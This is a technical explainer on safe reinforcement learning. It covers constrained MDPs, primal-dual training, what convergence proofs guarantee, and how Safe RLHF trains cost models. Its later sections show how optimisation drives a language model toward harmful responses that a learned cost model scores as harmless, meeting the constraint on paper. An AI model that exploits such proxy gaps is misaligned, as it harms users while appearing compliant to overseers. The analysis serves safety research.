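# What convergence proofs in safe reinforcement learning promise in deployment

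## What problem does safe reinforcement learning solve, and what does a convergence proof say?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, control robots, and adjust large language models after their initial training on text. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the cost, and the system should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its cost under a set limit. Many algorithms in the field come with a convergence proof, which shows that training approaches a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that respects the limit and earns close to the most reward the limit allows.

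The word "safe" has no settled meaning in reinforcement learning. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list several definitions of a safe agent: one that never reaches states people have labelled unsafe, one that acts and generalises in line with human desires, and one that can always get back to where it was, so that its errors are reversible. Convergence proofs mostly use a more modest definition that can be written as a formula.

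### A robot with a shortcut

Suppose a delivery robot makes trips across a hospital, and on each trip it can take a shortcut through a crowded ward or a longer, empty corridor. The shortcut saves time, so it earns a reward of 1, while the corridor earns 0. The shortcut also risks a collision with a patient, so the designers assign it a cost of 1 and the corridor a cost of 0. One possible policy for this robot is to take the shortcut with probability p.

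A discount factor γ of 0.9 gives each trip nine tenths of the weight of the one before, so a robot that always takes the shortcut has a total cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the designers set the threshold d at 3, a robot that takes the shortcut with probability 0.3 on each trip has an expected total cost of exactly 3. Its expected reward is also 3, which is the most any policy within the limit can earn.

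The general version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, fixed probabilities for which state follows which, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, a cost function c and a threshold d. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything random: the starting state, the policy's own choices and the way the world responds. With several kinds of harm there are several costs, each with its own threshold.

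The standard reference for this model is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as one controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput, which reflects the theory's early focus on networks and queues. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) had already given an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under constraints on how often each state and action occurs. Telecommunications examples still appear in the newest work, such as *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which opens with a wireless network whose controller maximises throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target.

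Language models fit the same mould, at least on paper. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the state be the prompt plus the conversation so far and the action be what the model generates next. Reward measures helpfulness. A second function measures harmlessness, and its expected discounted total must stay above a minimum. (Many papers write the constraint this way round, as a good to keep high. Flipping the sign turns it into a cost to keep low.)

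The formula allows behaviour that few people would call safe, for two reasons. First, it limits only the expected cost. A robot that takes the shortcut all day on 30% of days, and never on the others, has an expected cost of 3, which exactly meets the limit, although the total on its bad days is 10. Second, it discounts later costs. A robot that can count its trips can avoid the shortcut for the first twelve and take it on every trip after that. Its discounted cost is 10 × 0.9¹², or about 2.8, which is under the limit.

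Liu and colleagues justify discounting harm by the intuition that immediate outcomes typically matter more than distant ones, which is reasonable for helpfulness but much less so for injuries. It is more candid to say that discounting harm makes the mathematics easier. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out that if reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of "reward plus a multiple of cost" equals the value of the reward plus that multiple of the value of the cost. The method described in the next few paragraphs depends on this. They also describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint. A limit on the expected total cost is among the most popular, and most of the convergence theorems below concern it. Some of the others are far stricter, such as a cap on the cost at every step with probability 1.

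### Putting a price on cost

Limits are awkward to optimise against. Prices are easier, so the usual approach replaces the limit with a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost. This is the dual variable, or Lagrange multiplier, and the combined objective is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

When λ is fixed, the last term, λd, is constant, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. For the robot, the shortcut is then worth 1 − λ and the corridor 0. The best policy is always to take the shortcut if λ is below 1, and never to take it if λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, the routes tie and every mixture of them is equally good, including the 30% policy. Knowing the right λ is therefore not enough to determine the right policy. Lu and colleagues (among others) resolve this by adding a small bonus for randomness, which makes the best policy unique for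 each λ.

The example also shows why the best constrained policy may have to be random. Always taking the shortcut breaks the limit and never taking it leaves the allowance unused, so the best policy takes it with some probability. For problems with long-run average costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an optimal policy under K constraints needs to randomise in at most K states.

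Nobody knows the right price in advance, so a primal-dual method searches for the price and the policy together. It repeats two moves:

- improve the policy a little, treating r − λc as the reward;
- adjust the price, λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the second step as an update to the Lagrange multiplier, the weight of the penalty for violating the safety constraint. The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the constraint's limit and falls when the policy is below it, but never drops below zero.

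For the search to have a target, the theorems need Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with room to spare, so that C(π) ≤ d − ξ for a positive number ξ, the Slater gap. A robot that never takes the shortcut has a cost of 0 against a limit of 3, so ξ can be as large as 3. The condition guarantees strong duality, which means that the best achievable reward is the same whether one enforces the limit directly or uses the best Lagrange multiplier (the penalty per unit of cost). It also keeps that multiplier finite. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best multiplier is at most the reward given up by the policy with room to spare, divided by ξ. For the robot this bound is (3 − 0)/3 = 1, which equals the best multiplier.

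Ding and colleagues call the condition mild, because designers usually know some policy that is comfortably within the limit. That seems a fair reason to assume such a policy exists, but the size of the gap between the policy and the limit also matters. Lu and colleagues use the gap to measure how difficult the problem is, and it will appear in the denominator of the theorem.

### Thirty steps of the loop

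Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) give a small example in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, in which a language model has one prompt and two possible responses. The risky response has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. A second score, the constraint reward, is −0.7 for the risky response and 0.3 for the other, and its expected value must be at least zero. If the model gives the risky response with probability p, the expected value is −0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 − p, so p may be at most 0.3. This is the robot's problem reduced to a single trip, because the constraint reward is a threshold of 0.3 minus a cost, which is 1 for the risky response and 0 for the other.

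Li and colleagues add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, as is standard for language models. The penalty is 0.05 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They set the reference policy at p = 0.3, so the solution is to stay there, with the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the safety constraint) at 1. With that multiplier, the risky response is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the other is worth 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. Because the two are worth the same, only the penalty affects the choice of policy, and it is smallest at the reference.

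The loop is easiest to write with the log-odds x = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about −0.85 at the reference policy. Both step sizes are 0.6, and both moves use the current values of p and λ:

x ← x + 0.6 [1 − λ − 0.05 (x + 0.85)]

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.6 (p − 0.3))

Starting at the solution's own policy, p = 0.3, but with the price at zero, the loop produces these values:

| Step | Probability of the risky response | Price λ |
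|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 1.98 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| 27 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

At first harm is free, so the policy runs towards the risky response. The price starts to climb only once the limit is broken, and it passes its correct value of 1 around step 6, when the model is giving the risky response 82% of the time. Because the limit is still broken, the price keeps rising well past 1. That drives the policy down to almost no risk at all, the price drains away to zero, and by step 30 the cycle is starting again. Li and colleagues report the same failure to settle for the plain method on this problem, and they design a variant that anticipates the next step and does converge. (Small details matter here. If the price responds to the new policy instead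 of the old one, the same step sizes give a slow inward spiral near the solution.)

The mean probability of the risky response over the first thirty policies (steps 0 to 29) is 0.28, which is within the limit. However, eleven of those policies exceed the limit, some by a wide margin.

### A typical theorem

The theorem that Ding and colleagues prove is a good specimen. Their algorithm is a primal-dual loop like the one above, for any finite CMDP. The policy is a table with one adjustable number for every pair of state and action, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. Write πₜ for the policy at step t, π* for the best policy that respects the limit, and [x]₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. In terms of costs, after T steps:

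(1/T) Σₜ [ J(π*) − J(πₜ) ] ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T)

[ (1/T) Σₜ (C(πₜ) − d) ]₊ ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T)

The first line bounds the optimality gap, which is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy. The second bounds the constraint violation. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving them takes four times as many steps. Neither depends on the number of states or actions, which is a strong result because the problem is not convex in the table's parameters.

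For the robot, with γ = 0.9, the first bound is 700/√T. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so this bound is uninformative until T passes 4,900. For the violation, ξ can be any value up to 3, and a value near 0.7 gives the best bound, about 566/√T. Reducing that bound to a tenth of the threshold takes roughly 3.6 million steps. If the hospital tightens the limit a hundredfold, to d = 0.03, the Slater gap can be at most 0.03, and guaranteeing a violation of no more than a tenth of the new threshold takes about five trillion steps. These are worst-case guarantees, and real runs usually do much better. It is still a concern that the guarantee weakens fastest for the harms people most want to keep rare.

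The strength of such a theorem's guarantee depends partly on which policy it covers. The sums above run over all T policies, so the bound applies to their average performance, not to each policy individually. The usual way to apply this bound in deployment is to use a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random. Lu and colleagues observe that the constraint then holds only in expectation over the draw, so the policy drawn may violate it badly. The next section covers theorems that they and others have proved for the last policy instead.

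Ding and colleagues measure violation by averaging over the steps and then taking the positive part, so a cautious policy at step 20 offsets a reckless one at step 6. By this measure, the thirty steps in the table have zero violation.

The theorem just quoted involves no probability, because it assumes that the algorithm can compute every expected reward and cost exactly. Ding and colleagues also analyse versions that estimate these quantities from simulated runs. For an error of ε, the exact method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, while the sampled one needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs. The sampled method's guarantee covers only the expected violation. An expected violation of at most 0.01 still allows a 10% chance that a given training run ends with a violation of 0.1. Liu and colleagues study learning from human judgements, and their bound has further terms for the length of the sampled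 conversations and the number of questions put to people.

Safety guarantees also differ in when they apply. Kushwaha and colleagues separate methods that are safe during learning from methods that are safe only at convergence, and note that most theory is of the second kind. The survey by Wachi and colleagues allows a rough count as of 2024. For the expected-total constraint, it lists eighteen algorithms that learn by interacting with their environment. Six have proofs of both near-optimal reward and safety after convergence, and only one of those six is also provably safe during training. Public code is available for all of the other twelve, including well-known ones such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, but for only two of the six with proofs. Anyone who downloads a safe reinforcement learning algorithm will therefore probably get one without a convergence proof.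 The count slightly understates what has been proved about CPO, because Kushwaha and colleagues quote a bound on how far a single update can overshoot the limit, though that bound is not a convergence theorem.

### What the proof is about

A convergence proof is about an optimisation procedure inside a mathematical model. It shows that if the world is this CMDP and the computer carries out these updates, then the policies approach the best one that respects the limit. The proof doesn't describe the hospital itself, so an engineer who wants to use the theorem in a safety case (an argued and evidenced claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use) has to show separately that its five conditions hold for the actual robot and wards.

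- Known costs. The function c is part of the problem's definition, and the theorem bounds whatever c measures. Liu and colleagues do without a written cost function, but they assume a known formula linking the harmlessness of a conversation to the chance that a person approves of it.
- Exact projections. After each step Ding and colleagues cut the price back to the interval from 0 to 2/((1 − γ)ξ), which requires a value for ξ. Other algorithms also have to project the policy itself, or each action, back into an allowed set, and the proofs assume that this step is exact.
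- Convexity. Ding and colleagues show that the problem can be non-convex in the policy's parameters. They get around this with a table large enough to represent every possible policy. For a smaller class of policies, which in practice includes any neural network, their bounds gain an error term that more training does not remove.
- Stationarity. The transition probabilities, the costs and the distribution of starting states are the same at every step of training, and the promise extends to deployment only if they are the same there too.
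- Sampling. Either the algorithm knows every expected value exactly, or it can collect enough runs, from enough of the situations that matter, to estimate them. With a real robot, some of those runs go through the crowded ward.

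## Which policy does the guarantee cover, and which violations does it count?

Even if all five conditions held for the hospital robot, the theorem would not cover the policy the hospital is likely to install. Its bounds apply to the mixture of all the training policies, which takes a lot of storage. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on a language model with seven billion parameters. One copy takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a mixture of the policies from a thousand training steps would take 14 terabytes.

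Developers therefore keep the final policy and discard the rest. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this habit as giving up the guarantee for an easier implementation.

Small problems allow a less wasteful way to keep the guarantee. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each pair of state and action, and expected reward and cost are both linear in it. The average of all the training policies' occupancy measures belongs to a single policy, which has exactly the mixture's expected reward and cost. For the thirty steps in the last section, where there is only one state, that policy gives the risky response 28% of the time. With millions of states, an occupancy measure is too large to tabulate, and averaging neural network weights does not guarantee this match in reward and cost. The remaining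 option is the last policy, which may not converge.

### Why the last policy can circle the solution

In a one-trip version of the robot's problem, the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, and p may not exceed 0.3. The Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.3), and the solution is p = 0.3 with the multiplier λ = 1. If x = p − 0.3 is the policy's distance above the limit and y = 1 − λ is the multiplier's distance below its correct value, the Lagrangian becomes xy + 0.3. A function like xy is called bilinear because it is linear in each variable when the other is fixed.

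If the policy and the price both move at once, with step size α, one step of the primal-dual method is

x ← x + αy

y ← y − αx

Li and colleagues analyse the general case, in which a factor σ multiplies xy and therefore α as well. The matrix of this update has eigenvalues 1 ± iασ. The imaginary part means that each step rotates the point (x, y) around the solution, and the magnitude, √(1 + α²σ²), is the factor by which the step stretches its distance from the solution. That factor is always above 1. With ασ = 0.6 it is √1.36, so the distance grows by about 17% a step and a hundredfold in thirty steps. (A real policy cannot fly off like that, because p stays between 0 and 1 and the price never drops below zero. It ends up going round and round between those walls.)

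A smaller step size, the usual remedy for an unstable training run, only slows the divergence here. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) calculates that the factor is still 1.005 at ασ = 0.1, so the distance doubles in about 139 steps instead of fewer than five. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) proves the stronger result that no schedule of non-negative step sizes makes the simultaneous method converge on this problem. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which concerns pairs of neural networks trained against each other, shows that the average of the simultaneous iterates also diverges when the step size is fixed and the variables are unbounded. The averaged theorem avoids this by keeping the Lagrange multiplier within a bounded interval and using a smaller step size for it when the planned run is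 longer.

The 17% figure depends on updating the policy and the Lagrange multiplier simultaneously. If the multiplier is instead updated using the new policy, the iterates stay bounded but still do not converge. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that practitioners who train competing networks have long preferred this alternating method, even though most of the theory was about simultaneous updates.

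Language model training is not purely bilinear either, since the penalty for drifting from the reference policy pulls the loop inwards. In the thirty-step example, the calculated stretching factor near the solution is about 1.02 at the step size of 0.6. Below a step size of about 0.24, the factor falls under 1 and the loop spirals in, so the example oscillates because its steps are large. Li and colleagues chose large steps for their seven-billion-parameter model too, which they say they did to put the plain method in an unstable regime. Their experiment is a fair test of whether their variant is more robust, but it can't show how often an ordinary training run oscillates.

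### Four ways to make the last policy settle

The first repair is to regularise the Lagrangian by adding terms that curve it, so that it has a single solution and the algorithm is pulled towards it. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, reward the policy for randomness (its entropy) and add a term in the square of the Lagrange multiplier, both weighted by a small number τ. The last policy then converges, but to the solution of a slightly different problem. For the one-trip robot with τ = 0.1, the new solution is p = 0.404, which is a third over the limit. A smaller τ brings the new solution closer to the original one but weakens the pull. The alternative is to give the algorithm a stricter limit than the real one. With a limit of 0.19, it settles at just under 0.3. Ding and colleagues show that if this limit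 is suitably strict, the last policy does not violate the real one.

Optimistic methods change the update step and leave the problem unchanged. The extragradient method, their simplest relative, takes a trial step, computes the update direction there, and then moves from the original position in that direction. For the bilinear problem with a step size of 0.1, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* calculates that this look-ahead replaces growth by a factor of 1.005 per step with shrinkage by a factor of 0.995. The same formula gives a factor of 0.88 for a step size of 0.6. Optimistic methods avoid the extra gradient evaluation by using the previous gradient to predict the next one. Ding and colleagues and Li and colleagues both prove that methods of this family converge linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

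An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the constraint violation. This makes the correct policy the only optimum at the correct Lagrange multiplier, where every mixture of routes would otherwise tie. If the penalty's weight is 10 and the multiplier starts at zero, the method of Lu and colleagues gives the robot shortcut probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.325 and so on, halving the excess each time without overshooting. However, finding each probability requires solving a full policy-optimisation problem, which in general is not concave.

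Dual descent also solves a whole problem for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, finding the best policy for that value, with an entropy bonus, before adjusting the multiplier. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues showed that the algorithm need not solve this inner problem accurately. If the multiplier changes slowly enough, the best policy changes slowly too, and one policy update per multiplier update can keep up with it. At the end, their algorithm fixes the multiplier and computes a new policy for it. The theorem covers this new policy rather than the last one in the loop.

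### What the last-iterate theorems require

Lu and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones by counting how many policy-gradient evaluations each method needs to bring both the optimality gap and the violation down to about ε. The table below gives their entries for tabular policies, like those in the averaged theorem. Besides the papers already described, it covers dual methods by Ying and colleagues (2022) and Gladin and colleagues (2023), and work by Montenegro and colleagues (2024), Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) and Müller and colleagues (2024). "Bilevel" methods must solve an inner problem to sufficient accuracy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. Rates omit logarithmic factors unless the rate is itself logarithmic.

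| Result | Constraints | Rate | Assumes coverage? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, first result | Several | 1/ε² | Yes | Bilevel |
| Ying and colleagues, second result | One | ln(1/ε) | Yes | Bilevel |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | One | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Projects onto a restricted set of policies |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | One | ln(1/ε) | Yes | Constants may be unbounded |
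| Gladin and colleagues | Several | ln(1/ε) | Yes | Bilevel; holds only for very small ε |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Several | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Bilevel |
| Montenegro and colleagues | Several | 1/ε² | Yes | Constants may be unbounded |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Several | Not specified | No | |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | No | Finite horizon only |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | Several | 1/ε² | No | Bilevel |
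| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price | Several | 1/ε⁵ | No | |
| Lu and colleagues, the same with a warm start | Several | 1/ε³·⁵ | No | |

Halving the error takes four times the work at a rate of 1/ε², about eleven times at 1/ε³·⁵ and 64 times at 1/ε⁶. The averaged theorem in the last section had a rate of 1/ε², so the single-loop method needs more work to give a guarantee for a policy one can deploy. The extra work shrinks as the inner loop gets longer. With K policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which is 3.5 for one policy update and 2.75 for two.

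In the coverage column, coverage means that the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability. The hospital robot would have to begin some trips already wedged between two beds in the crowded ward, and for a language model, every possible partial conversation would need some chance of being the starting point. Earlier analyses needed coverage to show that the best policy's value changes smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. Lu and colleagues get the smoothness from the entropy bonus instead, so their theorems allow the robot to start every trip at its charging station.

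However, their experiments do not test whether the method works without the coverage assumption. In both of their multi-state environments, which have 21 and 25 states, the agent starts in a uniformly random state, which satisfies the assumption they removed. They also tuned each method by grid search and, among the settings whose final policy had a violation of at most 0.001, reported the one with the smallest optimality gap. The experiments do show smooth convergence without oscillation, but only the proof supports the claim that coverage is unnecessary.

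All the rates in the table are for exactly computed updates. Convergence is slower when an algorithm has to learn about its environment by acting in it. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed in the tabular case from order 1/ε¹⁴ to order 1/ε⁶. Halving the error now takes 64 times as many episodes, instead of about 16,000 times as many.

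### Whether good episodes can pay for bad ones

A last-iterate theorem describes where training ends. If the system learns in a real hospital, the policies along the way matter as well, and then it makes a great difference how one adds up their violations. Researchers use two totals:

weak violation = [ Σₜ (C(πₜ) − d) ]₊

strong violation = Σₜ [ C(πₜ) − d ]₊

The strong violation differs from the weak one only in the position of the brackets that discard negative values. Suppose the limit is 25 and the policies alternate between expected costs of 0 and 50. Each episode below the limit cancels one above it, so after 100 episodes the weak violation is zero. The strong violation counts 25 units for each of the fifty episodes above the limit, for a total of 1,250. The thirty-step example in the last section, whose weak violation was also zero, has a strong violation of about 3.9, thirteen times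 its limit of 0.3.

Most theorems of either kind show that the total violation is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. Even for strong violation, this guarantees little about the final policy. An algorithm that exceeds the limit by 25 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number has a strong violation of roughly 25√T after T episodes, which is sublinear. But it never stops violating the constraint, and anyone who stops training at episode 10,000 gets one of the violating policies.

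*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) closes this loophole by bounding the number of episodes in which the violation exceeds ε, for every ε at once. This bound forces the policies to converge, but their strong violation still grows in proportion to T^(6/7).

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, nearly eliminate that growth. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the limit by a safety margin during training. The excess over the real limit in each episode is then at most the optimisation and estimation error, plus the bias from regularisation, minus the margin. All of these shrink over time, but Zuo and colleagues make the margin shrink slowly enough to cover the rest. With high probability, total strong violation stays constant apart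 from logarithmic factors, and training still converges in the last iterate. The result holds for finite sets of states and actions.

The margin lowers reward. The total shortfall in reward, again counting only the positive part for each episode, is of order T^(5/6), so halving the average shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes. For methods whose guarantee covers only averaged policies, the total is of order √T, so halving the average takes four times as many.

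A "near-constant" bound can also be very large. The proof splits training into an early phase, in which the margin may be too big for any policy to satisfy, and a later one. It counts the maximum possible violation for every episode in the early phase. The length of that phase grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps in an episode. For the five-step episodes in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, that factor alone is about two million. On random problems with 20 states and five actions, FlexDOME kept violation near zero while two other methods oscillated. But Zuo and colleagues had multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical one was too conservative, so the theorem does not quite cover the algorithm they tested.

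### Four promises that sound alike

Strong violation prevents an episode under the limit from offsetting one over it, but it still allows averaging within a policy. The robot that took the shortcut all day on 30% of days met its limit through this averaging. Similarly, suppose the limit is 25 and a policy tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to decide whether the run's cost will be 0 or 50. The policy's expected cost is 25, so its strong violation is always zero, even though half of its runs have twice the permitted cost.

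Zuo and colleagues motivate the strong measure with automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches could do irreversible harm. That is a good reason to reject the weak measure, but the strong one can miss those breaches too, if they happen to individual patients under a policy whose average is acceptable. At least four different promises go by the name of constraint satisfaction:

| Promise | What it still allows when the limit is 25 |
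|---|---|
| The policy's expected cost is within the limit | Half of all runs cost 50 |
| With probability at least 1 − δ, training produces policies whose expected cost is within the limit | The same, and a chance of up to δ that training produces a policy over the limit |
| Every run's total cost is within the limit | A run with 25 unsafe steps that cost 1 each |
| No step is ever unsafe | Only harms that the cost function misses |

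The exact-computation theorems of Lu and colleagues are of the first type, up to the error ε. FlexDOME's guarantee is of the second type, with a bounded total of violations during training. The guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is also of the second type, and is among the more demanding of its kind. Given a policy known to be safe, there is a probability of at least 1 − 2δ that the algorithm keeps every policy it tries within the limit. The limit is still on expected cost, and Vignola and colleagues leave safety at every state to future work.

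In such a theorem, "with probability 0.99" usually refers to the chance that training succeeds, not the chance that a given run will be safe. Training depends on chance through the data the system happens to collect and any random draws the algorithm makes. The δ in the theorem is the chance that training goes wrong, for instance because the data were so unrepresentative that the algorithm's estimate of the environment is off by more than its stated margin of error. Every run after training also involves chance, but the expected cost already averages over it. A training process with δ = 0.01 can therefore succeed and still produce the coin-tossing policy, and making δ a thousand times smaller would not make any of that policy's runs safer. A developer also can't tell from the theorem whether a particular training process was one of the unlucky ones.

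If costs are never negative, a limit of d on the expected cost also restricts how often single runs can be costly. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction d/k of runs can cost k or more. With a limit of 25, at most half of runs can cost 50 or more, and the coin-tossing policy reaches exactly half. It is better to define the cost so that its average is the probability one cares about, for example by setting a run's cost to 1 if anyone is injured and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a limit of 0.001 on the expected cost then means that at most one run in a thousand injures someone.

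A limit of 0.001 on the probability of injury guarantees something about each run, and for some uses that might be enough. But a robot exactly at that limit would have a 63% chance of injuring at least one person over a thousand independent runs. The limit also leaves a Slater gap of at most 0.001, and the bounds are weakest when that gap is small.

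## What if the cost being constrained is not the harm people care about?

All four promises are about the cost function, so even the strictest does not limit harm that the function leaves out. How much it leaves out depends on where the function comes from.

Sometimes designers can write the cost function down in advance, as with the hospital robot, and the exact-computation theorems take such a function as given. In other cases they don't know the cost but can measure it. For example, they may not know how often the shortcut ends in a collision, but a bumper sensor records each one, and the average of n readings has an error of order 1/√n as long as the sensor is right on average. Theorems for online learning, such as FlexDOME's, include this estimation error in their bounds.

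No instrument records whether a language model's medical advice will hurt somebody, so developers ask people to judge a sample of responses, train a neural network called the cost model to predict those judgements, and use its score as the cost. The cost model's errors don't average out, because it gives the same response the same wrong score every time.

The formula that Liu and colleagues assume treats a person's approval as a noisy measurement of harmlessness. More often, a theorem treats the cost model's score as the cost itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves how accurately one can estimate the right Lagrange multiplier from a small set of prompts, assuming that the reward and cost models are fixed and bounded. The proof doesn't require the cost model to be correct, because the constraint limits only the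 model's score.

### The error the theorem leaves out

Let c*(x, y) be the true harm of response y to prompt x, ĉ(x, y) the cost model's score, and e = c* − ĉ the amount by which the score understates the harm. Averaging over prompts and over the responses of a policy π gives

C*(π) = Ĉ(π) + E_π[e]

A convergence proof keeps Ĉ(π) below the threshold, give or take a small optimisation error, and puts no bound on E_π[e]. Developers do measure the cost model's error, but usually on held-out examples from the same distribution D as its training data. The two averages are related by

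E_π[e] = E_D[(π/D) e]

where π/D is how much likelier a response is under the policy than in the data. The whole purpose of training is to change that ratio.

Suppose that harm is either 0 or 1, and that the cost model scores 99% of the training responses correctly. The other 1% are harmful responses that it scores as harmless. If training makes those responses 50 times more likely, they become half of the policy's responses. If the other half are harmless, the expected modelled cost is zero. The policy then satisfies even a cost limit of zero, although half of its responses are harmful.

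A factor of 50 doesn't take much optimisation. Language model training usually maximises r − λĉ minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy. Chittepu and colleagues show that the best policy for this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp((r − λĉ)/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If the training responses came from the reference policy, the missed 1% grows to half of the output once its net reward, r − λĉ, is β ln 99, or about 4.6β, above that of the rest. With β = 0.05, as in the thirty-step example, that is a difference of 0.23, well below the risky response's reward advantage of 1 in that example.

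Raising the multiplier λ makes this worse. The multiplier applies to ĉ, which is zero for the harmful responses that the cost model misses, so they are not penalized. As λ rises, the policy produces fewer of the harmful responses that the model catches and more of the ones it misses. If the cost model instead marks harmless responses as harmful, the policy avoids them and becomes less useful, but this matters much less for safety.

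### How Safe RLHF trains its cost model

The best-known method of this kind is Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge responses in two stages. Workers first marked each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness data train the cost model.

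The comparisons enter through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people judge response y more harmful than y′ with probability σ(C(y) − C(y′)), where C is the cost score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of 1 in the score corresponds to a probability of 73%. However, comparisons determine only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons alone can't establish which scores are within a limit. Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to fix a zero point. For a pair in which people judged y more harmful than y′, the loss is

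− log σ(C(y) − C(y′)) − log σ(s C(y)) − log σ(s′ C(y′))

where s and s′ are +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The last two terms act like comparisons with an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, whose score is zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score at most zero, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. A limit on the average is the weakest of the four promises, and it is even weaker here because scores can be negative. Nine responses that score −1 can offset one that scores +9. Markov's inequality, which limited the share of very costly runs in the last section, doesn't apply to costs that go below zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, a 2025 paper that builds on Safe RLHF, notes that Safe RLHF has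 no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times, with a new cost model each time. On test data, the first cost model classified 95.6% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe, the second 84.5% and the third 85.9%. Accuracy dropped in the round when the researchers began adding prompts designed to break the latest policy. Several things changed between rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it fits the derivation's conclusion that a cost model's accuracy depends on the responses used to test it.

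### A rival classifier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that a cost should not be learned from comparisons. In their example, one safe response always loses the harmlessness comparison to an even safer one, whose score is −0.9. Five responses make ten pairs but have only five safety labels, so there are two comparisons per label. At that ratio, the best-fitting score for the safe response is about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

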